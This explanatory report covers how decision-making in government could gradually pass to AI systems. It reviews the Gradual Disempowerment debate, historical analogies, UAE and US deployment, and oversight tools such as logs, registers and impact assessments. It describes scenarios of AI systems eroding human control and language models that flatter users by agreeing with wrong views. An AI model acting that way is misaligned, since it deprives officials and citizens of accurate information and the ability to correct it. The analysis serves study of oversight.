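# International agreements and internal oversight as safeguards against AI taking over government decisions

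## What gradual capture of government by AI means

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, summarise files, draft letters and flag suspected fraud, and some now let it complete whole transactions with no official involved. Much of this makes public services quicker. A small research literature, mostly from 2025 and 2026, describes an accompanying risk called gradual capture, in which accountable officials keep all their formal powers while real influence over decisions slowly passes to AI systems or to the people who control them. Proposed safeguards range from a simple list of the AI systems a ministry uses to a treaty between states.

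### One benefit claim

In an office without AI, a clerk opens a claim for a disability allowance and puts it in a queue. A caseworker reads the medical reports, notices that one is missing, and calls the doctor. She weighs what the applicant says about walking and cooking against what the doctor wrote, then decides. If she refuses the claim, the applicant can appeal, and she can explain the refusal because she made the decision herself. She also settles questions the statute leaves open, such as what counts as a short distance and how much weight to give a two-year-old report.

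Now the office buys an AI system to prepare cases. The system ranks the queue, which affects how long each person waits. It cuts forty pages of evidence to one, recommends a refusal and attaches a draft letter. The caseworker still signs and is still the legal decision-maker. This is already delegation, which means letting an AI system carry out part or all of a decision that an official used to make.

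A few years later the office switches to agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human intervention. The system collects the applicant's records from the hospital and the tax authority, applies the rules, issues the decision, and starts or stops the payment. Officials see the cases that the system marks as exceptions. The Week, an Indian magazine, asked what India could learn from such systems and warned of an agent that automatically cancels a benefit or denies a pension.

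Accountable people can keep their influence over government decisions even when an AI system handles nearly every file, as long as the minister knows what factors the system uses and can change them, caseworkers often overturn its decisions, and the office still has people who could do the work by hand. Delegation becomes capture as these conditions lapse without anyone choosing to end them. For example, a supplier's model update might increase refusals of back pain claims by a fifth. The ministry's policy would then have changed without a decision by parliament or the minister, and caseworkers who clear eighty files a day would have no way to notice.

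Gradual capture happens through steps that are each lawful and usually sensible on their own, unlike a coup, which is sudden, illegal and led by people who want power. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI systems to the secretariats of old empires and locates the danger in office routine, where the secretariat controls what gets reported upward, which context reaches the ruler and how the first draft reads. The secretariat can end up making the judgments while the ruler keeps only a ceremonial role.

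Lobbying is more similar to gradual capture. A company that lobbies its regulator argues, flatters and offers jobs, but the regulator still makes the decision, even if it is a bad one. In the benefit office, AI influences the decision as it is being made, through its rankings, summaries and default answers. Lobbying and gradual capture can reinforce each other, since a firm that sells AI to governments has a strong incentive to lobby for more of it.

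Finally, gradual capture differs from an ordinary software error. An error makes a system depart from what its owners wanted, and fixing it solves the problem, whereas capture can happen while every system works to specification. The distinction is less clear when an error persists despite complaints. *The Chancellor Trap* gives the example of an automated scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients. Officials presumed the notices were correct, so recipients had to prove them wrong, and the Cabinet was insulated from the results until their scale forced a Royal Commission. The paper also claims that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints long before, but this is conjecture. Still, the case shows how an arithmetic error becomes a loss of control when objections have to go through the same system that made the error.

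### The argument about states

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. They infer their conclusion about states from a claim about history and a claim about technology.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have historically served their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and administrators. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive institutions, because a government that wants an educated workforce and a willing army has reason to build schools and widen political rights. Elections are the visible way citizens steer a government, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect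 that the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more. This dependence also constrains autocrats, since even a totalitarian ruler has to staff his security service with people, who can refuse orders.

According to the paper, AI weakens that need in several ways. If AI systems do much of the work in an economy, they generate much of the tax revenue, and the government has less reason to care whether citizens are healthy and skilled. With automated surveillance and weapons, a government needs the loyalty of fewer people and may be able to stop protests before they start. If AI drafts statutes, interprets them and perhaps judges cases, officials and judges have less discretion, and the law may become too complicated for people to use without help.

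Elections and laws may survive while human influence over government fades. Politicians would still pass bills and oversight boards would still meet, but the politicians would ask AI systems which bills to pass, how to word them and what existing law says. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the same outcome could arise in public administration, such as in benefit offices. In this account, institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time they do, staff get less practice at judging, which makes the next bypass look more reasonable.

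Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. These states live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. A government that hardly taxes its citizens faces less pressure to give them a say, and it can spend the oil money on keeping elites and the army loyal. AI profits could have the same effect. The comparison fits ordinary citizens better than it fits rulers, because oil made many governments less answerable to their people but left the rulers firmly in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that with AI, rulers could lose power too.

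The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, the state may work very well, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster services, but citizens can no longer influence it. Absolute disempowerment is far worse. The state tries to preserve itself, governs through rules no human can understand and treats human involvement as a security risk, so people struggle to keep basic freedoms. The benefit office is an example of relative disempowerment. An applicant might get her answer in an hour instead of three months, and be right to prefer the faster service.

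The paper names three pressures that push governments to hand decisions to AI. The first is rivalry between states, because a country that keeps humans in defence or economic planning may fall behind one that does not. The second is efficiency, since software can work through the night and costs less than a civil servant over time. The third is rulers' desire for control. AI systems, if someone does control them, do not build a rival power base, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. These pressures can operate without a plot by machines or people.

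These arguments rest on history and incentives rather than measurements. The authors admit that they lack an outside reference point for how well a state serves its people, and they suggest proxies such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes and policy formation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. The claims about taxes and armies depend heavily on that assumption, but the claim about official discretion depends on it much less, since a mediocre system can displace a caseworker's judgment if the office is busy enough.

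### Would leaders lose power as well?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the sharpest reply, describes itself as rough notes. It agrees that states lose a reason to look after citizens once their labour has little economic value. But it doubts that the people in charge would lose out too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued aims other than those of the people they serve.

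A few countries and companies lead in AI, and the essay estimates that dozens of people control them. If their AI systems are aligned, these people can ask truthful and very capable advisers where events are heading. If they learned that they were about to lose control, they would want to prevent it, and they are few enough to strike a bargain. The more likely danger is therefore that power ends up with a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. The essay offers a hunch that a world in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

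One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that formal power can stop being real power, and gave the British crown as an example. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from a chain of bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they levied and could spend the proceeds. Today he can do neither, though the work is still done in his name. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. On that reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by peaceful concessions.

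The same author set out two possibilities for whom a government's AI obeys. If the systems serve the institution, the people in it end up approving what the systems propose, and no person holds much power. If the systems serve a particular person, such as a president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which the author expected both the state and its citizens to fight. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the first possibility, asking why office-holders would not see it coming and adjust the systems' goals. Gradual capture covers both outcomes because neither gives the benefit applicant any influence back. The disagreement matters mainly for deciding how to respond.

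Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit how far AI may act alone, together with work to make laws and institutions understandable to people. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value people give up under a limit, the more tempted they are to evade it, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind.

If concentrated power is the main danger, requiring a human signature offers no protection when the signer belongs to the small group holding that power. Oversight then needs to track who can instruct the systems, who can alter them, and who outside the executive can see the instructions. The essay also cautions against keeping people in the work for its own sake, since an aligned system might well judge disability claims more fairly than a tired caseworker. It favors postponing much of the effort because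 a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better.

That last point is the weakest, because an office that has let its experienced caseworkers go cannot take the work back in a month, however well it now understands the problem. But avoiding AI has risks too. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes free societies as keeping to a narrow corridor between a state strong enough to dominate everyone and one too weak to govern. Powerful AI could push a country out of that corridor in either direction. A government that refused to use it might be unable to govern companies and groups that did.

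### How far governments have gone

Governments today are far from the AI-run states discussed in this debate. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, studied 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, from tax administration to the courts. It found that governments use AI most in public-facing services and internal operations. Fewer of the 200 uses assist policymaking, and very few concern policy evaluation. About six in ten are meant to automate, streamline or tailor services, and nearly half are meant to improve decision-making, sense-making or forecasting.

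The scarcity of AI in policymaking is only partly reassuring, because the government decision that matters most to a person may be made in service delivery, such as the outcome of a disability claim. The OECD also warns that its findings do not generalise to all government AI, because it drew the cases from desk research, meetings with officials and its own data collections. Officials told the OECD that older, narrower systems may have become so familiar that nobody reports them any more, in which case the count misses some of the longest-standing delegation to AI.

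Agencies that have an AI system do not always act on its output. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a fraud detection model in a tax department. The model correctly flagged fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for dealing with the flags. The officials kept their influence by default, but the public benefited little.

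The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is trying to move much faster. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a two-year plan to shift half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI capable of "autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He called AI an "executive partner" and said the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. A UAE Government page (2026) also includes government operations in the 50 per cent target and gives 2028 as the deadline. In May the Cabinet told each ministry to form a team under its own minister, with targets and indicators, and approved training for 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

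Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports the safeguards that Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described at a conference in Dubai. Every federal AI agent has to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and both AI systems and humans audit the logs continuously. The government mapped all its services and is keeping agents out of the roughly 30 per cent where it judged the risk of a mistake too high. Al Olama called decisions that would affect someone's livelihood "a red line". If an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

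A red line at decisions affecting livelihoods should keep the disability claim in human hands, but it comes from a minister's remark on a panel, and the Cabinet announcements of April and May contain nothing like it. One of the first federal agents is for tax auditing, which can quickly affect a person's livelihood. A control tower that keeps a complete log is a strong defence against unintended drift. If the worry is concentrated power, it matters a great deal who controls the tower, and The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the country has no democratic checks and limited press freedom.

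The progress reported by late 2026 was real and mostly routine. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the state news agency, lists an Abu Dhabi platform that renews certain licences before the holder asks, a trade licence renewed through an agent in the emirate of Ajman in July, and a Dubai utility that says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days. These examples come from individual emirates, and the survey gives no figure for the share of services converted so far towards the federal target. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council went further in September, when it first used an AI platform to analyse proposals and prepare summaries before its meetings. This is a small step, but it puts AI between the leadership and its papers, which is where *The Chancellor Trap* predicts that judgment will slip.

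On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI and a shared federal platform called FedAI. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported the first outside partners two days later. The strategy aims to halve the time government takes to carry out operations and develop strategies, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). It therefore extends to the policy work where the OECD found little use of AI. The listed targets cover speed, accuracy, training and secure infrastructure, but not how often officials overrule an agent or whether staff could still do the job without one.

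Speaking of AI safeguards generally, Al Olama also said that a state which accepts limits while its rival refuses them ends up worse off, Gulf News reported. A government might therefore hesitate to bind itself. Internal oversight can do little about this because it deals with how a government uses AI: which decisions it delegates, who checks them, and whether an applicant can get a person to reopen her file. The pressure to delegate more, and sooner, comes partly from outside the country, and only an agreement with other states could ease that part.

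## How influence passes from officials to AI systems

Before an official signs a decision, someone has to find the relevant documents, summarize them, write a draft, propose an answer and choose how to measure good work. An official who hands these tasks to an AI system still signs, but may have little left to decide. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Xuechen Niu of Northern Arizona University traces similar transfers of influence through three Chinese dynasties and then looks for signs of them in modern statistics, though the historical evidence is more convincing.

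### What the official stops seeing

An AI system that answers from an office's own files usually uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, scores how similar each document's list is to the question's, and passes only the best few matches to a language model. A caseworker can read all of those matches and still know nothing about the documents that were left out. Law Gazette quotes Alex Smith of the software company iManage, who warns lawyers that they cannot tell what an AI research tool left out unless they go back to the source.

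*The Chancellor Trap* finds a precedent in the Tang dynasty. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders faster than the civil service could. These messengers, known as Commissioners for Privy Affairs, gradually came to decide which reports the emperor read first. This let them influence him without forging anything, because news of a famine could not affect his decision to approve a campaign if it arrived afterward.

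An office can expose this kind of filtering only if it logs what the search rejected. Niu calls such a log "negative provenance". It would list the documents that reached the language model, those the search found but ranked too low, and the passages the software cut for length, each with a reason such as "too old" or "wrong jurisdiction". An auditor could then check whether letters from applicants' own doctors are regularly rejected. The log would not show documents that were never added to the store.

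A summary hides how much doubt and disagreement the originals contained. British officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. The government said this took around two hours and cost £240, followed by 22 hours of expert checks (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). If the 22 hours are total working time, they come to about a second and a half per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. A theme that the tool missed would be hard to spot. Officials could find such gaps by having people sort a random sample of responses without the tool, and by linking every theme to the responses behind it.

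A risk label is an extreme form of summary. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that flagged possible fraud in childcare benefit claims and counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Families labelled "high risk" faced strict enforcement and debt collection. Case officers could in theory review each file, but Niu argues that the label created a presumption of guilt that the officers could not overcome.

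When the system also writes the draft, the official sees only one line of argument. Fluent prose makes errors harder to notice. In a 2023 American case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Invented cases have since appeared in some official judgments in England and Wales, according to *In the news*, a bulletin from the Solicitors Regulation Authority. An office that keeps the prompt, the first output and every later edit can see whether its staff changed anything of substance.

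In Ming China, drafts written for the emperor became his default decisions. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself, which left more paperwork than one man could handle. A Grand Secretariat took over the reading and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own answer. The official history of the Ming records that he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

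When an AI system recommends refusing a disability claim, the caseworker does not see how close the case was or what other outcomes the law allowed. She also has a personal reason to agree, since she can blame the system for a mistake if she followed it but not if she overrode it. The office could detect routine agreement by tracking how often staff accept recommendations and how long they spend on each file. But a high acceptance rate could also mean that the system is good, so the office needs staff to decide some cases before they see the recommendation.

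Finally, managers may judge a system's results by a measure that the system itself supplies. *The Chancellor Trap* cites a widely used health-risk algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the problem went largely unnoticed until outside researchers audited the algorithm. Managers who looked only at the cost predictions would have concluded that it worked. They needed a measure that did not come from the algorithm, such as a medical examination. In a benefit office, the results of appeals could serve this purpose.

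Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. These preferences are an imperfect measure of a good answer because people often prefer agreement. Niu cites research in which models agreed with users' stated views even when those views were wrong. A minister who asks why her plan will work may therefore get a list of reasons that it will. An office can test for this by asking the same question with the opposite slant and comparing the answers.

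Niu compares this training to an episode at the Qin court in the third century BCE. The chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the Second Emperor and called it a horse. He later had the officials who said it was a deer prosecuted, and the rest were then afraid to contradict him. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao's courtiers contradicted the emperor to please the chancellor, while a flattering model agrees with the ruler who is using it. In both cases, though, the ruler stops receiving accurate bad news because the person or system that delivers it is penalized.

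### Why careful officials stop checking

Economists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out and knows more about how it was done. Here the official is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The verification gap is the difference between what the official formally approves and what she can check. It can grow without bad intent on either side.

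Suppose a caseworker clears eighty files in an eight-hour day. She has six minutes for each, but rebuilding the evidence behind one recommendation takes an hour. Checking pays for her only when

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* is what she loses by letting an error through, and *c* is the cost of the check. If one recommendation in fifty is seriously wrong, she has to spend about fifty hours to catch one error. If the supplier improves the system so that one in five hundred is wrong, it takes five hundred hours. So a better system makes each check less worthwhile, even though the applicant who receives the rare wrong refusal is just as badly off as before.

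A wrongful refusal also harms the caseworker much less than the applicant. The applicant may be unable to pay her rent, while the caseworker may have an awkward conversation with a manager. So even a diligent caseworker can rationally get into the habit of approving the AI system's recommendations, apart from any automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

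Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, are more optimistic. They argue that officials can check a model's output without understanding its inner workings, just as managers supervise staff without knowing how their brains work. If a system highlights the disputed points in two documents, a person can check the documents to see whether it got them right. They think this kind of check is always feasible as long as the law going in and the decision coming out are both readable. When nobody is responsible for a decision, they blame choices people made in designing the system and the institution.

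In their example, an official can confirm in a minute that a highlighted point is really in dispute, but finding a dispute that the system failed to highlight requires reading both documents in full, which is the work the office bought the system to avoid. Officials can therefore check for false statements fairly quickly, but checking for omissions takes almost as long as doing the job by hand.

Niu proposes four countermeasures in *The Chancellor Trap*, which in effect try to change how much effort checking and approval take. The negative provenance log makes omissions easier to find. For high-stakes decisions, a forced pause makes approval harder, because the official has to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down a reason before the system accepts her signature. A separate safety unit could block new versions of the system, and its staff would not depend on the team trying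 to raise the performance scores. Niu would judge the unit's independence by its record of delaying or stopping releases. The last proposal is to pair each initial output with a critique or counter-case and record how someone settled the disagreement.

The log seems the most promising of the four. Auditors can analyse it across thousands of files to find patterns that no caseworker would notice, without seeing inside the supplier's model. The pause depends on a busy person's attention, and that person may learn to paste in the same reason every time. A counter-case helps less if the same model writes it, because the model may have missed the same documents both times. Niu doubts that organisations under competitive pressure will slow themselves down, and looks instead to procurement standards and regulation.

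### Do capable states hide their AI failures?

If officials approve too much, some of the resulting errors should eventually become public. *The Chancellor Trap* predicts that errors surface less often in highly digitalised states, because their administrations absorb complaints and mistakes internally. Niu tests this prediction with yearly data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024.

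The main outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and controversies, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. Digitalisation comes from the Online Service Index, the part of the United Nations' e-government index that rates the scope and sophistication of online public services. In simplified form, the main model is

*incident(i, t) = a(i) + b × online services(i, t − 1) + c × t + controls + error*

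where *i* is a country and *t* a year. The term *a(i)* gives each country its own baseline, so the model compares a country with itself in other years. The controls are income per person, urbanisation and high-technology exports. Niu also runs a logit model, which works with the odds of an incident, and two models with other outcomes.

| Outcome | Explanatory variable | Coefficient (standard error) | Observations |
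|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80, from 10 countries |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48, from 6 countries |
| Incidents per million people, logged | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80, from 10 countries |
| Concentration of AI talent, logged | Human capital | 0.492 (0.261) | 80, from 10 countries |

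The UN scores online services from 0 to 1. In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident, but this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. In the logit model, the same rise is associated with a fall of nearly half in the odds. That result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the model leaves out four countries that had incidents either every year or never. Even the logit result is shaky, because standard errors that group observations by country tend to be too small when there are so few countries. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so a yearly dataset has to repeat or estimate many of the values.

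Even a solid correlation could mean either that digitalised states hide their failures or that they have fewer of them. Niu concedes that the data cannot distinguish the two, because a bureaucracy that conceals every failure leaves the same public record as one that never fails. Niu leans towards concealment, citing the Dutch childcare case and Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme. Both countries score highly on digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time with little public attention. These cases show that a lack of reported failures can be misleading, but we know about them because they became scandals, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens.

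Press coverage could also explain the result, because an incident enters the database only after someone reports it publicly. Each country's baseline accounts for lasting differences such as language, but not for changes in how much its newspapers write about AI. The outcome also counts any AI incident, including those at private companies, and it is not obvious how better online tax forms would reduce reports of a company's faulty chatbot.

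Niu takes the third row of the table as a sign that digitalisation affects whether failures surface, but not how many there are once they do. Niu describes this model as covering only cases where an incident was observed, but the model uses the same 80 country-years as the first one, and the logit sample shows that some of those had no incident. The appendix models add no support because they compare types of market economy and leave out online services.

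Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", and the evidence is too thin to support more. A better test would compare failures reported in the press with those that auditors, ombudsmen and courts find in the same countries. If the press reported fewer failures in digitalised states but audits found just as many, concealment would be the more likely explanation.

### AI text in British law

Little can be established about AI's role in writing legislation when no record of it exists. Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup*, an investigation for the British magazine New Statesman, that an act of Parliament contains text written by a large language model. The evidence is an account from officials who work on AI in government. One of them said that when a newspaper reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to write laws with AI, they were tempted to reply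 that Britain had got there first. Dunn names neither the officials nor the act.

The government has neither confirmed nor denied the claim. In May 2026, Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds was asked whether the department had used AI to help draft legislation. He replied that officials across departments "most commonly" use it to "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts", which leaves open whether AI also writes some clauses. He added that a lead human drafter remains responsible for each draft, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary answers.

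Other answers were just as vague. The technology department said that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation or policy, but gave no such assurance about officials (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). The business department said that AI helps its staff produce first drafts and that a person must review the output (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2026). House of Commons staff who help members draft their own bills can use Microsoft's Copilot, but nobody records whether they do (Parallel Parliament, *Legislative Drafting*, 2026). A minister also admitted that the government does not count how many of its answers to Parliament involve AI (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026).

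Without records, outsiders have to infer AI use from the writing. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* reported that researchers in Edinburgh and Sweden analysed 4,200 motions submitted to the UK Parliament since 2022 and found AI-assisted text in 243. The share rose from 3.5 to 15 per cent, and none of the members involved had openly disclosed using AI. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* explains that the researchers built their detector by having a chatbot rewrite 1,400 British motions from before 2021, each from a summary. Motions do not change the law, and a detector is more reliable for estimating a trend than for proving who wrote a particular sentence.

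A few AI-written words in an act may matter very little, since Parliament can read and amend them. Dunn also reports that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review. That could matter far more, because such an analysis can affect how much money goes to hospitals or housing, and members of Parliament see the final allocations but not the analysis behind them.

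The US Department of Transportation plans to go further and have AI draft its rules. Undark (2026) reported that the department's general counsel told staff that Google's Gemini should be able to produce a draft rule in 20 minutes, and that the department should get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that agency officials apparently believe AI can do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. "We want good enough," the general counsel said, according to meeting notes quoted by ProPublica. The department's rules cover aircraft and gas pipelines, and an engineer still needs as long as before to work out whether such a rule is safe, even if Gemini can write it in minutes.

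Other drafting offices are more cautious. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws* reports that New Zealand's office tested whether a model could write a first draft of the notes explaining each clause of an amendment bill, for a drafter to review. Legislators rely on such notes to understand what they are voting on, so the verification gap could extend to them too. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel is also trialling AI, according to its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026).

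### When nobody can take the work back

An office can reverse each of these steps while it still has people who know how to do the work. Jessica de Mounteney, who heads the British government's drafting office, told Brecknell (2026) that about ten of its about 50 people will retire in the next seven to nine years. Drafters build their judgment over many years, partly through junior work. If AI takes over the junior work, she said, the office has to find another way to teach those skills.

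De Mounteney also said that language models cannot yet do the analysis needed to interrogate policy proposals, so they cannot yet draft for complex ideas. She tells people that when something is very difficult to draft, the policy does not make sense. A drafter who gets stuck goes back to the department and asks what the minister wants to change. The office could lose that warning if it used a model that turned confused instructions into smooth clauses.

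Schmitz and Bryson argue that a civil service needs enough people to absorb crises and turnover while keeping its institutional knowledge. It also benefits from its staff's different moral outlooks, because some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing when others would not. Automation tends to move discretion from many front-line officials to a few system designers and data analysts. A government that depends on one supplier's system may also find it hard to refuse the supplier's terms.

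As officials lose skill, the verification gap widens even if the AI system never changes. An experienced caseworker might need an hour to rebuild the evidence in a file, while a colleague who has only ever approved the system's recommendations might need a day or be unable to do it at all.

It is unclear how far this has gone in practice. De Mounteney described a concern about the future, not a measured decline. An office could measure any decline by having staff decide a sample of files without AI each year and comparing their speed and error rates over time. It would need to start before the experienced staff leave, or it would have no baseline.

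## Registers and impact assessments

An auditor cannot sample a system's decisions or read its logs without knowing that the system exists. In 2021 the US Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine-learning model to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, but did not report it publicly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) that the officials responsible had not asked about AI outside their own technology office.

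An AI register is a public or internal list of the AI systems a government body uses. For riskier systems, governments often add an impact assessment, a written study of what the system is for, what data it relies on and whom it could harm. The assessment is normally done before the system is used.

### One system under the US rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides how US federal agencies register and check their AI. Its main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept many of its safeguards. Suppose the disability benefit office belongs to a federal agency.

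The agency has to list the system while still buying or building it. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the entry states what problem the system should solve, what it produces, who supplied it and whether it uses personal data. It also gives the system's stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired).

Next the agency decides whether this use is high-impact. OMB defines a use as high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to government services. It presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including decisions on benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. A use can still be high-impact if a caseworker signs the decision. If the agency thinks the presumption is wrong, an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a post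 that every agency must fill.

A high-impact system needs seven minimum practices, though the wording leaves agencies some room in most of them.

| Practice | What the agency has to do | Room in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before deployment and plan for its risks | An agency without access to the code or data can query the system, or send test data to the supplier |
| Impact assessment | Study the purpose, data, costs and likely effects before deployment | Updates "as appropriate" |
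| Monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the system or its use | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who act on the output | "Sufficient" training has no definition |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal | "When appropriate" |
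| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

In the impact assessment, the agency compares the system with its existing process and sets dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments before signing, so if the system later refuses valid claims, at least one named person will have read the warnings and approved it.

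The agency can try the system in a pilot first. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. Claimants should be able to opt out "when possible".

After deployment, the agency has to reassess the system when a change makes the earlier tests misleading. If a supplier's update raised refusals of back pain claims by a fifth, for example, the agency would have to reassess the system, but it could do so only if it noticed the change. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Caputo goes further and proposes defining when a model update amounts to amending the rule the model applies. The agency would have to follow a legal procedure for such an update, as it would if it had rewritten the rule itself.

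If the system falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. To do so, the officer has to find that following the practice would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer renews each waiver every year, reports it to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. The agency lists a retired system in one more annual inventory and can then remove it, so a claimant contesting an old refusal may have to search past inventories.

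The chief AI officer has conflicting duties, because the same person promotes AI across the agency, oversees compliance and grants the waivers. The officer will be tempted to grant a waiver when it keeps a popular tool running and embarrasses nobody.

### What happened at the deadline

According to Caputo, OMB's 2025 inventory, updated on 13 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. About half of the total (1,818) were deployed or being piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

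These numbers are a poor guide to how fast agencies are adopting AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent, because they start from different totals for 2024. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, that the increase came mainly from research uses the agency had previously left out, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

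Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that did not meet the standards.

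Other agencies reclassified some high-impact systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Department of Energy did this in April for two Microsoft Copilot products at one of its laboratories. That may well have been right, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had posted no update. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and search for the face in a database.

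FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, dropped the independent review of a document search tool. The tool did not need a waiver, because the Department of Energy had classed it as not high-impact.

The public inventories made some checking possible. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and the independent review incomplete. FedScoop also reported that, according to the inventories, part of the health department uses AI to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. This use is relevant to the worry about concentrated power because the system checks officials' work against the president's instructions.

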